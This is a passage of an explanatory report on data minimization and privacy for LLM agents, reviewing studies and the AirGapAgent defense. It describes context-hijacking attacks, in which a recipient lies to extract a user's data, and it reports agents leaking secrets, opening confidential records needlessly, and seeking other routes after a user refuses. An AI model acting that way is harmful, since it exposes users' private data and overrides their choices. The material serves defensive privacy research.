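The program first has a language model, GPT-4o, mark every piece of personal information in the message and write a vaguer version of each. It then has three options for each item: keep it, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder that gives only its type. Ten items allow 59,049 combinations, so the order in which the program searches them matters.

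Before the main search, the program tests removing and generalizing each item while keeping all the others unchanged. If the answer fails both times, the program marks the item to keep. In the booking, if we leave Sam's offer aside, it would mark the surname and the peanut allergy to keep. The phone number and the email address would both stay undecided, because the answer can pass with either one removed or generalized while the other is present.

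The main search begins with the most private version still allowed. For the booking, that version has only the surname, the allergy and "over 18". It fails because the restaurant can't contact her. The program then creates new versions, each of which relaxes one item by one step, from removed to generalized or from generalized to kept. It puts them in a priority queue, which returns the most private version first. Versions with "a mobile number" or "takes medication" fail too, and the program relaxes them further. It stops when it reaches a version with the real email address or the real phone number, whichever ranks as more private. The search can therefore handle cases where either of two items would be enough, which item-by-item testing can't.

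To sort the queue, the program has to determine which of two versions is more private. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to do this, using 4,840 pairs labelled by OpenAI's o3 model. They then compared its output with human judgments on 150 pairs, each rated by at least five people. The small model's choice matched the human label on 71% of all pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. Raters reached that level of agreement on fewer than half of the pairs. Reasonable people therefore often disagree about which version is least revealing, and a single ranking for all users will be wrong for many of them.

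The utility check depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the model must give the correct answer in all five runs. For open-ended messages, the program replaces the placeholders in the model's answer with the original details. GPT-4o then judges whether the result covers every key point, using the answer to the full message as a reference.

Restoring removed details matters a lot for agents. A restaurant needs a surname for a booking, but the model writing the request doesn't. The model can use "NAME1", and a program on the user's device can fill in the surname before sending the request. The removal rates below therefore describe what the model needs, and a recipient who has to act on the data may need more.

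### What the search found

Zhou and colleagues used 533 messages from four datasets. ShareGPT (176 messages) and WildChat (139) contain real conversations with chatbots. MedQA (108) has medical exam questions, and CaseHOLD (110) has multiple-choice questions about legal cases. They ran the search with nine models, six of which appear here.

| Model answering the message | Removed, open-ended | Generalized, open-ended | Kept, open-ended | Removed, multiple-choice |
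|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

How much personal data an agent needs depends on the model as well as the task. GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details in open-ended messages, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without only 19.3%. Stronger models generally needed less, but size doesn't explain everything, since Exaone Deep needed more than a Qwen model with less than a quarter of its parameters. This creates a trade-off, because the models small enough to keep everything on the user's phone need the most data, while those that need the least usually run on a company's servers.

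The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much data a model can do without. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times in a row. This let them attribute any later failure to the missing data, but it also left them with easy questions. On MedQA, the search removed 647 of 743 pieces of health information, and GPT-4.1 nano still picked the right diagnoses and treatments, which a doctor could hardly do with so little information. The answer options help, and the models may have seen the questions in training, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues say future work should consider. A lucky guess can also count as a success, since the search tries many versions and stops at the first one that works. The open-ended figures are the better guide for an agent, although they rely on GPT-4o to judge what a good answer needs.

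The researchers also tested whether two other language models could infer the original details from the minimized messages. The models guessed correctly for 2.7% to 7.7% of removed items, depending on the dataset, and for 5.6% to 14.9% of generalized ones. In WildChat, the share of names that the models recovered on their first guess fell from 90.3% in the original messages to zero in the minimized ones. The models had only the text, while a restaurant that can look up an email address in its customer records has more information.

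The search is poorly suited to running inside a working agent. For open-ended messages, it uses the model's answer to the full message as a reference, so the model has to receive all the data before the program can work out what to withhold. The search also needs repeated attempts, and an agent can't make forty trial bookings at a real restaurant. A developer could instead run the search in advance with invented users and a simulated restaurant, then turn the results into fixed lists of the data needed for common tasks.

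### Why asking the model directly leads to oversharing

Asking a language model which details a task needs would take much less computation than searching for the minimum. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the same three options, and the models' choices mostly revealed more than the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5.

The gap is easiest to see on CaseHOLD, which has 402 personal details. The search showed that GPT-4.1 could do without 401 of them, but when asked to choose for itself, GPT-4.1 removed none and made 380 vaguer. Claude Sonnet 4 could do without all 402 but kept 194. GPT-5 did best, removing 348 compared with the search's 397. Most of the models tended to make details vaguer rather than delete them, even though their instructions ranked deletion as more private.

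Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may lack awareness of what information they need to solve a task. That is plausible, but their instructions also didn't say which model would answer the message. Qwen2.5-0.5B may need a detail that GPT-5 can ignore, so some of the oversharing could be sensible caution. The search also missed the true minimum in a fair number of cases, especially on open-ended messages, because a model's direct choice was more private than the search result and still passed the utility check.

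The result gives agent developers a reason not to trust a minimizer just because it is a capable model. A minimizer that works field by field, as AirGapAgent's does, makes narrower decisions, but developers still need to compare its choices with the data the task turned out to require.

### Whether an assistant works better the more it knows

Many people who build assistants would object to this approach. A good human assistant knows her employer well, and nobody limits her to the minimum information for each task. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Each platform has data only on what a user does on its own service, while the user can combine data from all of them and also knows her life events and the reasons for what she does. An agent with the combined data could make recommendations that no single platform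 can. For Friday's dinner, it might notice that she has just finished a month of late shifts and choose somewhere quiet.

The older evidence comes from recommender systems. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested how well two standard algorithms could predict film ratings from only part of each user's history. With seven ratings per user, withholding about 90% of the data on average, the better algorithm's typical error rose from 0.818 to 0.843 stars on a scale that runs up to five. The loss is small, but ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The algorithms also had the full histories of other users, who made up 70% of the total, so they needed little data from each new user.

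Some individuals had large losses in quality that did not show in the average. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish minimization that preserves average quality from minimization that preserves quality for each user, and found the second harder to achieve. They also warn that people with unusual tastes or from minority groups may have to provide more data to get the same service.

Five years later, Leysen and colleagues studied the per-user version and showed that the amount of data needed depends heavily on the quality threshold. For one algorithm on Netflix data, keeping 98% of the original quality required 49.3% of the viewing history, while keeping 100% required 98.5%. Two percentage points of quality determined whether about half of a person's history was "necessary", and the law doesn't specify which threshold to use.

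Recommending films is a narrower job than assisting someone, so *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) is the more relevant test. Hayashi and Shin gave two recent models 180 requests from invented users with long chat histories and asked them to pick the reply that best suited each user from four options. Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 54.4% of the time with the whole history and 21.7% with none, which is slightly worse than guessing. It again scored 54.4% with the 5% of the text most similar to the request, and 70.0% with only the passage that contained the relevant preference, about 1% of the text. GPT-5.6-terra showed the same pattern, except that it scored 2.8 points lower with the 5% than with the full history.

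The objection is right that an assistant that knows nothing about the user does badly, but these results contradict the claim that more data is always better. The surplus 99% lowered both models' scores by 15.6 points. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, offers an explanation: the systems retrieve memories even when they are irrelevant, and the models then give them too much weight. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists the resulting faults, including replies that are repetitive, invasive or based on stale information.

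Liu and colleagues test whether personal data helps by replacing one of the user's records with a similar record from a stranger and checking whether the result gets worse. If the stranger's record works just as well, the user's record served only as an example of the task, and a developer could supply an invented one instead.

A stronger objection is that nobody knows in advance which 1% of the history a request will need. The morning routine that suits a user may depend on a remark she made weeks earlier about night shifts, even though her request shares hardly any words with it. On this view, the system must store everything, even if it releases only a small part for each task. Hayashi and Shin's method found the relevant passage for only 61% of requests, and it had to process the entire history to do so. Their results support using a small subset of the data for each task, but they can't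 show that the system should store less.

Their experiment also showed a risk of selecting by similarity. Some invented users mentioned a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. The short extracts could include the preference without the request to forget it, and accuracy on questions involving these requests was 16.7 points lower than with the full history. Hayashi and Shin conclude that a system has to carry out such requests in the stored history itself.

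### Where the calculation stops working

The definition assumes that someone can tell whether a task succeeded. This is possible when the task is to reserve a table under a particular name. But a request to "book somewhere nice" has no correct answer, and only the user can judge the result, after eating there. Zhou and colleagues did include open-ended messages, but they first discarded those without a clear task. Their judge also looked at whether an answer covered the key points, so it could easily miss that a restaurant suggestion was adequate but dull. Hayashi and Shin's multiple-choice format avoids the problem by supplying the right reply in advance.

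Kochar and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that an agent's exact data needs are unknown when it starts. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday, and the restaurant replies that it is full, offers a garden table on Saturday and asks for a deposit. The agent now needs her calendar and card details, and perhaps needs to know about her hay fever, none of which it needed for the Friday booking. A developer who tries to cover every such change in advance will end up giving the agent most of the user's stored data.

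The alternative is to recalculate at each step, with the restaurant's latest message as part of the task. That keeps the subset small, but it also lets the restaurant decide what is necessary. An agent following the formula would release even a passport number if the restaurant insisted on one. To refuse or question such a request, the agent needs another standard, such as what the user would be willing to share.

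## Predicting what the user would agree to share, and when to ask

An agent that considers only whether a task needs data will make mistakes when the user doesn't want to share data the task needs, or is happy to share data it doesn't need.

### Where need and willingness differ

Suppose a user asks her agent to book a hotel. She has a bad hip and walks with a cane, but she could manage in any room, so the agent can make the booking without mentioning it. But this hotel gives guests with a disability a larger room near the lift at no extra charge. Many people would gladly disclose a bad hip to get that room, though others would rather walk farther than have a hotel keep a note about their health.

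A user may not want to share information even when it answers a compulsory question. Suppose a job application requires an explanation for any employment gap of more than six months, and the user spent most of 2024 recovering from depression. The full explanation is in her medical notes, but she may not want an employer to know it. She might prefer to write "personal leave", or to apply somewhere else.

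Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table for a user with a peanut allergy. The restaurant needs to know about the allergy, and she is happy to share it, but she wants to tell the waiter herself because the last kitchen that read about it on a form served her plain rice. She agrees to share the fact with this recipient and objects only to the channel. If the agent leaves the remarks box on the booking form empty, it has to tell her, or nobody may mention the allergy.

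If an agent expects a user to be reluctant to share data, it has a good reason to hold that data back, even when the task needs it. Expecting her to be willing is a weaker reason to release data that the task doesn't need, because a model's guess that she would say yes isn't the informed consent that Kochar and colleagues require. For example, if mentioning a user's hip problem might get her a better hotel room, the agent should ask whether she wants that room. If she does, getting it becomes part of the task, and mentioning the hip problem may become necessary.

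### Why the request does not settle the question

A user who asks an assistant to book a hotel doesn't specify that the hotel may have her name but not her bank balance. She relies on norms that any human assistant would know, but these leave many cases open. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) asked eight people what information 14 kinds of online form need, from newsletter sign-ups to bank accounts. They counted a type of information as necessary for a form only if no rater disagreed. This produced 50 combinations of form and information type marked necessary, 460 marked unnecessary and 232 left unsure. Applying regulations on matters such as medical records and large cash purchases reduced the unsure combinations to 185.

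People differ in what they would agree to share. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, showed 169 Americans situations in which someone passes on private information. Each situation came in nine versions, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one situation, a person tells a mutual friend about a survivor of partner violence. The mildest version reads "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The fullest gives her name, says she jogs in the park and names the place where she attended a support meeting. In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions and rejected others, so an agent often has to decide how much to say as well as whether to say anything.

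Two people who judged the same situation from the same role gave matching answers on 59% of the versions, on average. One person's answers in two different situations matched on 64%. Participants accepted about half of all versions, so random answers would match roughly half the time. So a person's answers about other situations predict her next answer slightly better than other people's answers about the same situation do. But the researchers chose situations that break common privacy norms, and people probably agree more about ordinary bookings.

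Some preferences don't exist until the question comes up. The user may never have considered whether a hotel should know about her hip until she sees the sentence the agent proposes to send. Guo and colleagues expected people to have trouble writing down their own rules, so they asked participants to judge finished messages.

Her answer may also depend on who sends the message. Participants who read that an AI assistant would send it were no stricter overall, but they were less willing to accept messages that identified someone. For example, when participants imagined receiving a message about the sender's own life, their acceptance of the fully identifying versions was 28 to 30 percentage points lower if an AI assistant sent it. Participants who imagined an assistant sending such messages about them were also less accepting of identifying versions. An agent that copies how openly the user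 writes to her friends may therefore share more than she would want it to.

### How closely models match people's judgments

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early test comparing models with general opinion. Its benchmark, ConfAIde, uses five human ratings per item. When people and GPT-4 rated how sensitive different types of information are, their ratings had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.10 on the benchmark's 270 short stories, in which one character could reveal a friend's secret, often to help someone else.

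The second figure exaggerates the problem. A majority of raters favored revealing the secret in only 9 of the 270 stories, and a correlation is hard to interpret when nearly all the human answers are the same. The leaks are better evidence. Over ten attempts per story, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in 22% of the stories and ChatGPT in 93%, although both models were instructed to consider privacy norms. ChatGPT could usually recognize the norm even though it didn't follow it, since it was wrong only 4% of the time when the researchers asked directly whether revealing the secret was acceptable.

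Ghalebikesabi and colleagues got better results by separating the decision to share information from the task of filling in the form. In their simplest design, a single model did both, leaving blank whatever it considered inappropriate to share. With Gemini Ultra, this agent filled 21% of the fields it should have left blank. In another design, a separate call to the model described each flow in terms of contextual integrity, then decided whether to fill the field. This reduced the error to 1% and raised the share of fields filled correctly from 79% to 86%. The model could also decide to ask the user, which the researchers counted as correct where the raters were unsure. However, forms with one fact per field are easier to handle than free conversation.

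Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, tested free-form messages and other actions by agents, using 3,516 annotations from 599 people. The annotators compared two responses to the same task and marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant. They agreed with one another about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time. These figures look similar until one allows for chance, which Cohen's kappa does:

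$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, and the annotators' actual agreement was only slightly higher, which gives a kappa of 0.12. For leaks, kappa is 0.56. The annotators didn't see the agent's tool results or memories, so they noticed omissions mostly when the other response contained the missing fact. Their judgments are therefore better evidence about oversharing than about excessive withholding.

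Models came fairly close to the annotators in judging leaks. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 responses themselves and measured how well other judgments agreed with those labels. On leaks, four models averaged a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the annotators' majority view. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59. The models' average rose to 0.54 when they could see how people had judged the other response to the same task.

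Acting as an agent, GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 23.3% of the 200 test scenarios. When instructed to protect privacy, it still leaked in 14.5%. The test included only scenarios in which models had already leaked, so these figures don't measure how often an agent leaks in everyday use.

Training can improve a model's choices, but the result depends on what the training rewards. CI-RL, a method that Lan and colleagues published in 2025, trains models to reason about contextual integrity. Its reward checks whether the output includes listed required strings and omits listed forbidden ones. Tamber and colleagues instead used a reward model that is given people's judgments and explanations for two earlier responses before it compares new ones. They tried both methods on Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model.

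| Version of the model | Responses that leak | Responses that omit relevant information | Responses that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| After CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| After training with people's judgments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

CI-RL reduced leaks partly by training the model to say less, so more responses lacked something relevant. Training with people's judgments reduced both problems, although two thirds of the responses still had at least one of them. The models that scored these results used people's annotations, much as the reward model did, which may favor training with people's judgments.

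All of these tests measure agreement with general norms or with a group of raters. Predicting an individual's decisions is harder. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how each of the same 169 people would decide in a new situation. GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time without history and 72.5% after seeing the person's answers to six other situations. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 54.3% to 57.8%.

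Most of the worst mistakes were too cautious. In 433 cases, a model mispredicted every version of a situation, and in 261 of these it predicted refusal throughout when the person accepted everything. GPT-5.4 made this mistake in the case of a coach who told a close friend about an athlete's medical problem, because it gave the coach's professional duty more weight than the person's record of tolerating disclosures. It also made the opposite mistake, predicting that someone sharing his own finances would be comfortable with any wording. That mistake matters more for a personal agent, which mostly handles the user's own data.

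*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy for a model that predicts whether users will grant an agent access to data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it was confident. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Participants in this study decided fairly consistently within a context and mostly agreed with one another, while CIDER uses situations people disagree about.

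### Rules, past choices, norms and questions

A developer can let the user state her preferences in advance, for example in a privacy directive. She can read and change the directive, and it doesn't interrupt a booking, but it covers only the cases she thought of. "Never share health information" stops the agent from telling a restaurant about her antidepressants, but it also stops the agent from mentioning her peanut allergy. A rule can instead tell the agent when to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants set standing rules before a simulated day with an assistant. The assistant then either followed the rules automatically or used them to decide when to ask.

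A stated preference also works only if the recipient honors it. Kochar and colleagues trace this problem in earlier web privacy signals. Do Not Track let people object to tracking through their browsers, but it relied on companies to regulate themselves, and it failed. Global Privacy Control has had more success because California law supports it and state attorneys general enforce it. An agent can follow its user's directive when it decides what to send, but once the hotel has the data, the user depends on the hotel and the law to protect it.

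Past choices can cover situations that a short directive misses, and a few examples help. Wu and colleagues' model was right 66.9% of the time without any permission history, and one to four examples raised its accuracy by 10.8%. But clicks don't always reflect preferences. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A model that learns from those clicks may treat approvals given out of tiredness as evidence that the user is willing to share.

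The history is also sensitive, since a list of what someone hides and from whom would interest an employer or an ex-partner. This risk is harder to avoid because the models that use such a history best, according to the CIDER results, usually run on a company's servers.

An agent can apply social norms without any history of the user's choices, so they work from the first booking. They are enough to keep the agent from telling a restaurant about the user's antidepressants, since hardly anyone would want to share that. They work less well where people differ in what they would share. In a follow-up analysis of the CIDER data, GPT-5.4's predictions for the individual did at least as well as norm-based predictions in 83% of cases. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean the norms were usually wrong.

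If a user hasn't formed a preference yet, an agent can learn it only by asking her, which works only when she is available. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with one missing fact, which was available from the user, a public source or a confidential record. The agents opened the confidential record in 30% of runs when the user was available and in 45% when she wasn't, although the public source would have been enough. An agent that relies on questions therefore needs a safe default for when the user doesn't answer.

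These methods work best together. The agent can use norms to make a first estimate of whether the user would agree, then adjust it based on her past choices. Her directives can set limits that no estimate overrides. The agent must then decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on.

### A rule for sharing, withholding or asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the user would agree to share an item. Let $H$ be the harm if the agent shares it against her wishes, $B$ the benefit she loses if it withholds something she would have shared, and $A$ the cost of asking her. The expected costs are

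$$C_{\text{share}} = (1-p)H, \qquad C_{\text{withhold}} = pB, \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = A$$

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. With the illustrative values $H = 20$, $B = 5$ and $A = 1$, in arbitrary units, asking has a lower expected loss than sharing when $p$ is below $1 - A/H = 0.95$, and a lower expected loss than withholding when $p$ is above $A/B = 0.2$. The agent should therefore ask whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.95.

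| Chance that she would agree | Cost of sharing | Cost of withholding | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Withhold |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Share |

The range is wide because a question does little harm here compared with either mistake. If $A$ rises to 4, the range disappears, and the agent should share when $p$ is above 0.8 and withhold when it is below. In general, asking can be the best choice only if $A$ is less than $HB/(H+B)$.

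$H$ and $B$ also depend on the item. If telling an employer about the user's depression would do ten times as much harm, $H$ is 200, and the agent needs to be 99.5% sure she would agree before it shares without asking. If leaving out the peanut allergy could put her in hospital, $B$ might be 500. The agent should then leave it out without asking only if the chance she would agree is below 0.2%, so in practice it should ask or share. If a task has no use for an item, $B$ is zero and the agent should always withhold it, as data minimization requires.

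How well the rule works depends on how accurately $p$ is estimated. When Wu and colleagues' model was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, just below the 95% that the example requires for sharing without asking. That average covers both predicted refusals and approvals, and some predictions will be safer than others. Even so, the result suggests that a good predictor can replace fewer questions than its accuracy might imply.

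Sharing a less revealing version is often better than any of the three options in the rule. In the job application, the agent can describe the gap as "personal leave." It can ask the hotel for a room near the lift without mentioning the guest's hip, although the guest may then miss the free upgrade. A vaguer version usually lowers $H$ and raises $p$. When the agent asks for permission, it can offer the user both the vaguer and the full wording, since most people in the study by Guo and colleagues accepted some versions of a message and rejected others.

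### When people stop reading the questions

The rule assumes that she considers each question, but people often don't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes research from before AI agents that found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Approving requests without real review is a symptom of approval fatigue.

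Studies of agents suggest that users may skip approval prompts or dismiss them without reading carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The sample was tiny and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often approval works.

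The effect on the rule is easy to calculate. Suppose the user reads a share $q$ of the questions and approves the rest without looking. Asking now costs

$$C_{\text{ask}} = A + (1-q)(1-p)H$$

With the same illustrative numbers and $q = 0.5$, asking is best only when $p$ is between about 0.73 and 0.90. If she reads a quarter of the questions or fewer, asking is never better than both alternatives. Three careful readers in 16 is less than a quarter, although people may read a question about their medical history more carefully than one about a file command.

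Asking the user more questions can reduce her protection. An agent can save her attention for decisions that matter by reusing an earlier answer when the same fact goes to the same recipient for the same purpose. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* reuses consent within set boundaries, which let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without a new prompt. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), many commercial agents rely on constant approvals, and often the only alternative they offer is a language model that reviews actions with little or no user control.

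The agent's question should also include the fact to be shared, the recipient and the benefit, so that the user can decide without opening anything else. "Tell the hotel about your hip to get a room near the lift?" includes all three, whereas "Allow the agent to submit this form?" doesn't show what the form contains.

An agent also has to apply a refusal to other ways of sharing the same information. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. That helps if she has blocked a broken tool. But if she has refused to let the agent mention her allergy on a restaurant's form, emailing it to the restaurant would defeat the purpose of her refusal. The agent should record which fact she refused to share and with whom, as well as which tool she blocked.

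### Data about other people

The user's mailbox contains other people's data, and she can't agree to share it on their behalf. Sam may have told her about his diet, divorce and new job in a single email. If the agent asks her whether it may tell the restaurant that Sam is diabetic, her answer shows whether she is willing to share this, but not whether Sam agrees.

In the ConfAIde stories, raters nearly always preferred that the character keep a friend's secret, even when revealing it might help someone. In 90% of the stories where the majority favored keeping the secret, at least four of the five raters did. An agent can therefore treat a fact shared in confidence as off limits without a detailed model of the user's preferences.

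Most information in a mailbox doesn't come with such a clear signal. *It's My Agent, Not Me* includes 40 situations about someone else's data, which participants judged as the sender, the recipient or the person the data was about. Senders and the people the data was about did not differ significantly in how much they accepted overall or in how they reacted to identifying details. Users may therefore be no more careless with friends' data than the friends themselves would be, at least in an online survey. But that is an average, and two people in the same role gave matching answers only 59% of the time, so the user's answer is a poor guide to what Sam in particular would say.

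Removing names helps more with other people's data than with the user's own. When the information was about other people, acceptance fell about three times as steeply with more identification as with more detail, on the scale of the study's statistical model. When senders shared their own information, the two effects were about the same size. For Friday's booking, saying "one guest has diabetes" is better than naming Sam. Leaving out the name helps less if the booking is for two and the restaurant already knows that the user isn't the guest with diabetes.

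The share, withhold or ask rule also needs to change here. If $p$ is the chance that the user agrees, it doesn't measure Sam's wishes. Replacing it with the chance that Sam agrees solves only part of the problem, because Sam bears the harm while the user gets most of the benefit. Adding the harm and benefit together lets her convenience outweigh his privacy. A safer design adds a separate condition that the agent shares identifiable information about Sam only if he provided it for this purpose or agrees when asked.

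If Sam wrote "I'm vegetarian, please let the restaurant know", the agent can tell the restaurant about his diet without mentioning his divorce. If he mentioned his diabetes only in passing, the agent can book the table without mentioning it and suggest that the user ask Sam whether the restaurant should know.

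## AirGapAgent: selecting the data before the conversation starts

An agent can correctly predict what its user would share with a restaurant and still reveal her medical history if the restaurant convinces it that the circumstances have changed. Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google designed AirGapAgent in 2024 to prevent this. The system selects the user data needed for the task before the recipient sends its first message, and the language model that talks to the recipient gets only that data.

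### Context hijacking

Bagdasarian and colleagues base AirGapAgent's design on a threat model, a set of assumptions about who may attack and how. They assume that the user, her stored data and the task she describes are trustworthy, but that the recipient may not be. The recipient knows which fields the user data store has, such as "medications", but not what they contain. It also knows the agent's language model, instructions, privacy directive and task. It can send any message but can't alter the agent. The attack succeeds if the recipient obtains data that is inappropriate to share for the task, and fails if the agent refuses or gives a false answer.

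A recipient may ask for too much information, as when a restaurant asks whether a guest is married. In context hijacking, the recipient also lies about the situation, for example by claiming an emergency or inventing a practical need, to make sharing look appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues compare this to phishing, in which a fraudster invents unusual circumstances to get someone's bank details.

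The AirGapAgent paper argues that training alone can't stop an agent from being tricked into revealing personal data. A developer can train a model never to give out bomb-making instructions, but a similar ban on mentioning the user's antidepressants wouldn't work, because her doctor may need to know about them. The agent has to judge from the context whether to share the information, and in an ordinary agent that context includes the recipient's message. A good enough lie in that message could fool even an agent with perfect judgment about privacy norms, since sharing the data would be right if the story were true.

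### Separating the data from the conversation

The defense depends on a distinction between two contexts. Let $t$ be the task, $q$ the recipient's question and $U$ the user data store. The full context $c$ includes the question, while the base context $c_0$ contains nothing from the recipient:

$$c = (q, t), \qquad c_0 = (t, U)$$

The minimizer $M$ works from the base context and the privacy directive $d$. It produces the task-scoped subset:

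$$U_{\min} = M_d(t, U)$$

A second component, the conversational agent $A$, then answers the recipient using the subset instead of the whole store:

$$\text{answer} = A_d(q, t, U_{\min})$$

The protection works because the minimizer's formula doesn't include $q$. A dishonest restaurant may still convince the conversational agent that it urgently needs the guest's medication list, but the agent doesn't have the list. At worst, the agent reveals everything in $U_{\min}$. AirGapAgent is named after air gaps in computer security, where a system has no network connection and people carry data to it by hand.

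In the experiments, the minimizer was a language model that worked in two steps. First, it received the task, the directive and the names of the fields, but not their contents. It decided whether the user should reveal each field and gave a short reason. For Friday's booking, it might allow "name", "phone number" and "allergies" but not "current medications". In the second step, the model received these decisions and all of the user's data, and copied out the allowed parts.

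The conversational agent also worked in two steps. It first considered whether the recipient's question was appropriate for the task, then used that reasoning to answer or refuse. The baseline agent used the same two prompts but had access to all the stored data, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the minimizer.

### The 2024 experiment

Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, generated 20 profiles of invented Americans. Each profile had 26 fields covering contact details, health and lifestyle. The eight tasks included booking a table, arranging a job interview, preparing for a doctor's appointment and getting ideas for a film. In each test, the recipient asked for one field in a single message, and the agent chose among the true value, two false values and a refusal. Combining every profile, field and task gave 4,160 questions. Gemini Ultra also wrote the hijacking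 messages.

The privacy score is the share of inappropriate data that the agent withheld, and the utility score is the share of appropriate data that it provided. The researchers didn't count it as a leak if the agent happened to pick the true value of a field that the minimizer had withheld.

The best-known results come from an easier part of the test, which used 20 fields and six tasks where it was clearer what to share.

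| Model | Agent | Privacy, plain question | Privacy, under attack | Utility, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Baseline | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | Baseline | 95.7% | 37.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemini Pro | AirGapAgent | 97.6% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | Baseline | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
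| Mistral Large | Baseline | 88.9% | 34.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 95.7% | 90.9% | 83.2% |

With Gemini Ultra, one hijacking message extracted more than half of the protected data from the baseline agent. The same attack reduced AirGapAgent's privacy score by only half a point. AirGapAgent also lowered utility by about ten points, because the minimizer withheld some data that the recipient should have had.

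AirGapAgent did worse with GPT-4, still revealing 13.2% of the protected data under attack. But the minimizer barely reduced utility, since the baseline agent with GPT-4 already withheld a fifth of the appropriate data. Under attack, that baseline provided all of the appropriate data. A utility score can therefore be misleading on its own, because an agent that shares nearly everything will also share the appropriate data.

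On the full test, with all 26 fields and eight tasks, the baseline with Gemini Ultra fell from 88.5% to 33.1% under attack, while AirGapAgent fell from 96.8% to 93.2%. Without an attack, AirGapAgent's utility was 83.9%, compared with 91.6% for the baseline. These figures are a better guide for developers than those from the easier test, because real tasks include the debatable fields it left out. All four models date from early 2024 or before, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. But the reason the attack failed doesn't depend on the model, as long as the minimizer selects well.

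### Escalation

A minimizer that works before the conversation can't predict everything the recipient will legitimately need. A doctor's office might ask about the patient's exercise habits, which her request for an appointment didn't mention. AirGapAgent handles this by escalating the request to the user, who decides whether the recipient may have the item. If she approves, the system adds the requested item $u$ to the directive $d$, which becomes $d + u$. Each approval covers one item. Bagdasarian and colleagues leave approval for whole groups, such as all health data, to future work.

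The experiment didn't test escalation, but we can roughly estimate how often it would occur from the full test, where AirGapAgent failed to provide 16.1% of the appropriate data. If each failure led to an escalation, a task that needed six facts would produce about one question for the user on average.

Escalation also gives the attacker another target. The restaurant can't reach the minimizer, but it can send the user a false story, which she may believe, as people do with phishing emails. The paper's design even allows the recipient to question her directly. A safer system would write the question itself and show the recipient's explanation only as an unverified claim. For example, "The restaurant wants your medication list and says that it is for the kitchen" would give the user a fair chance to notice that something is wrong.

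### What an attacker can still obtain

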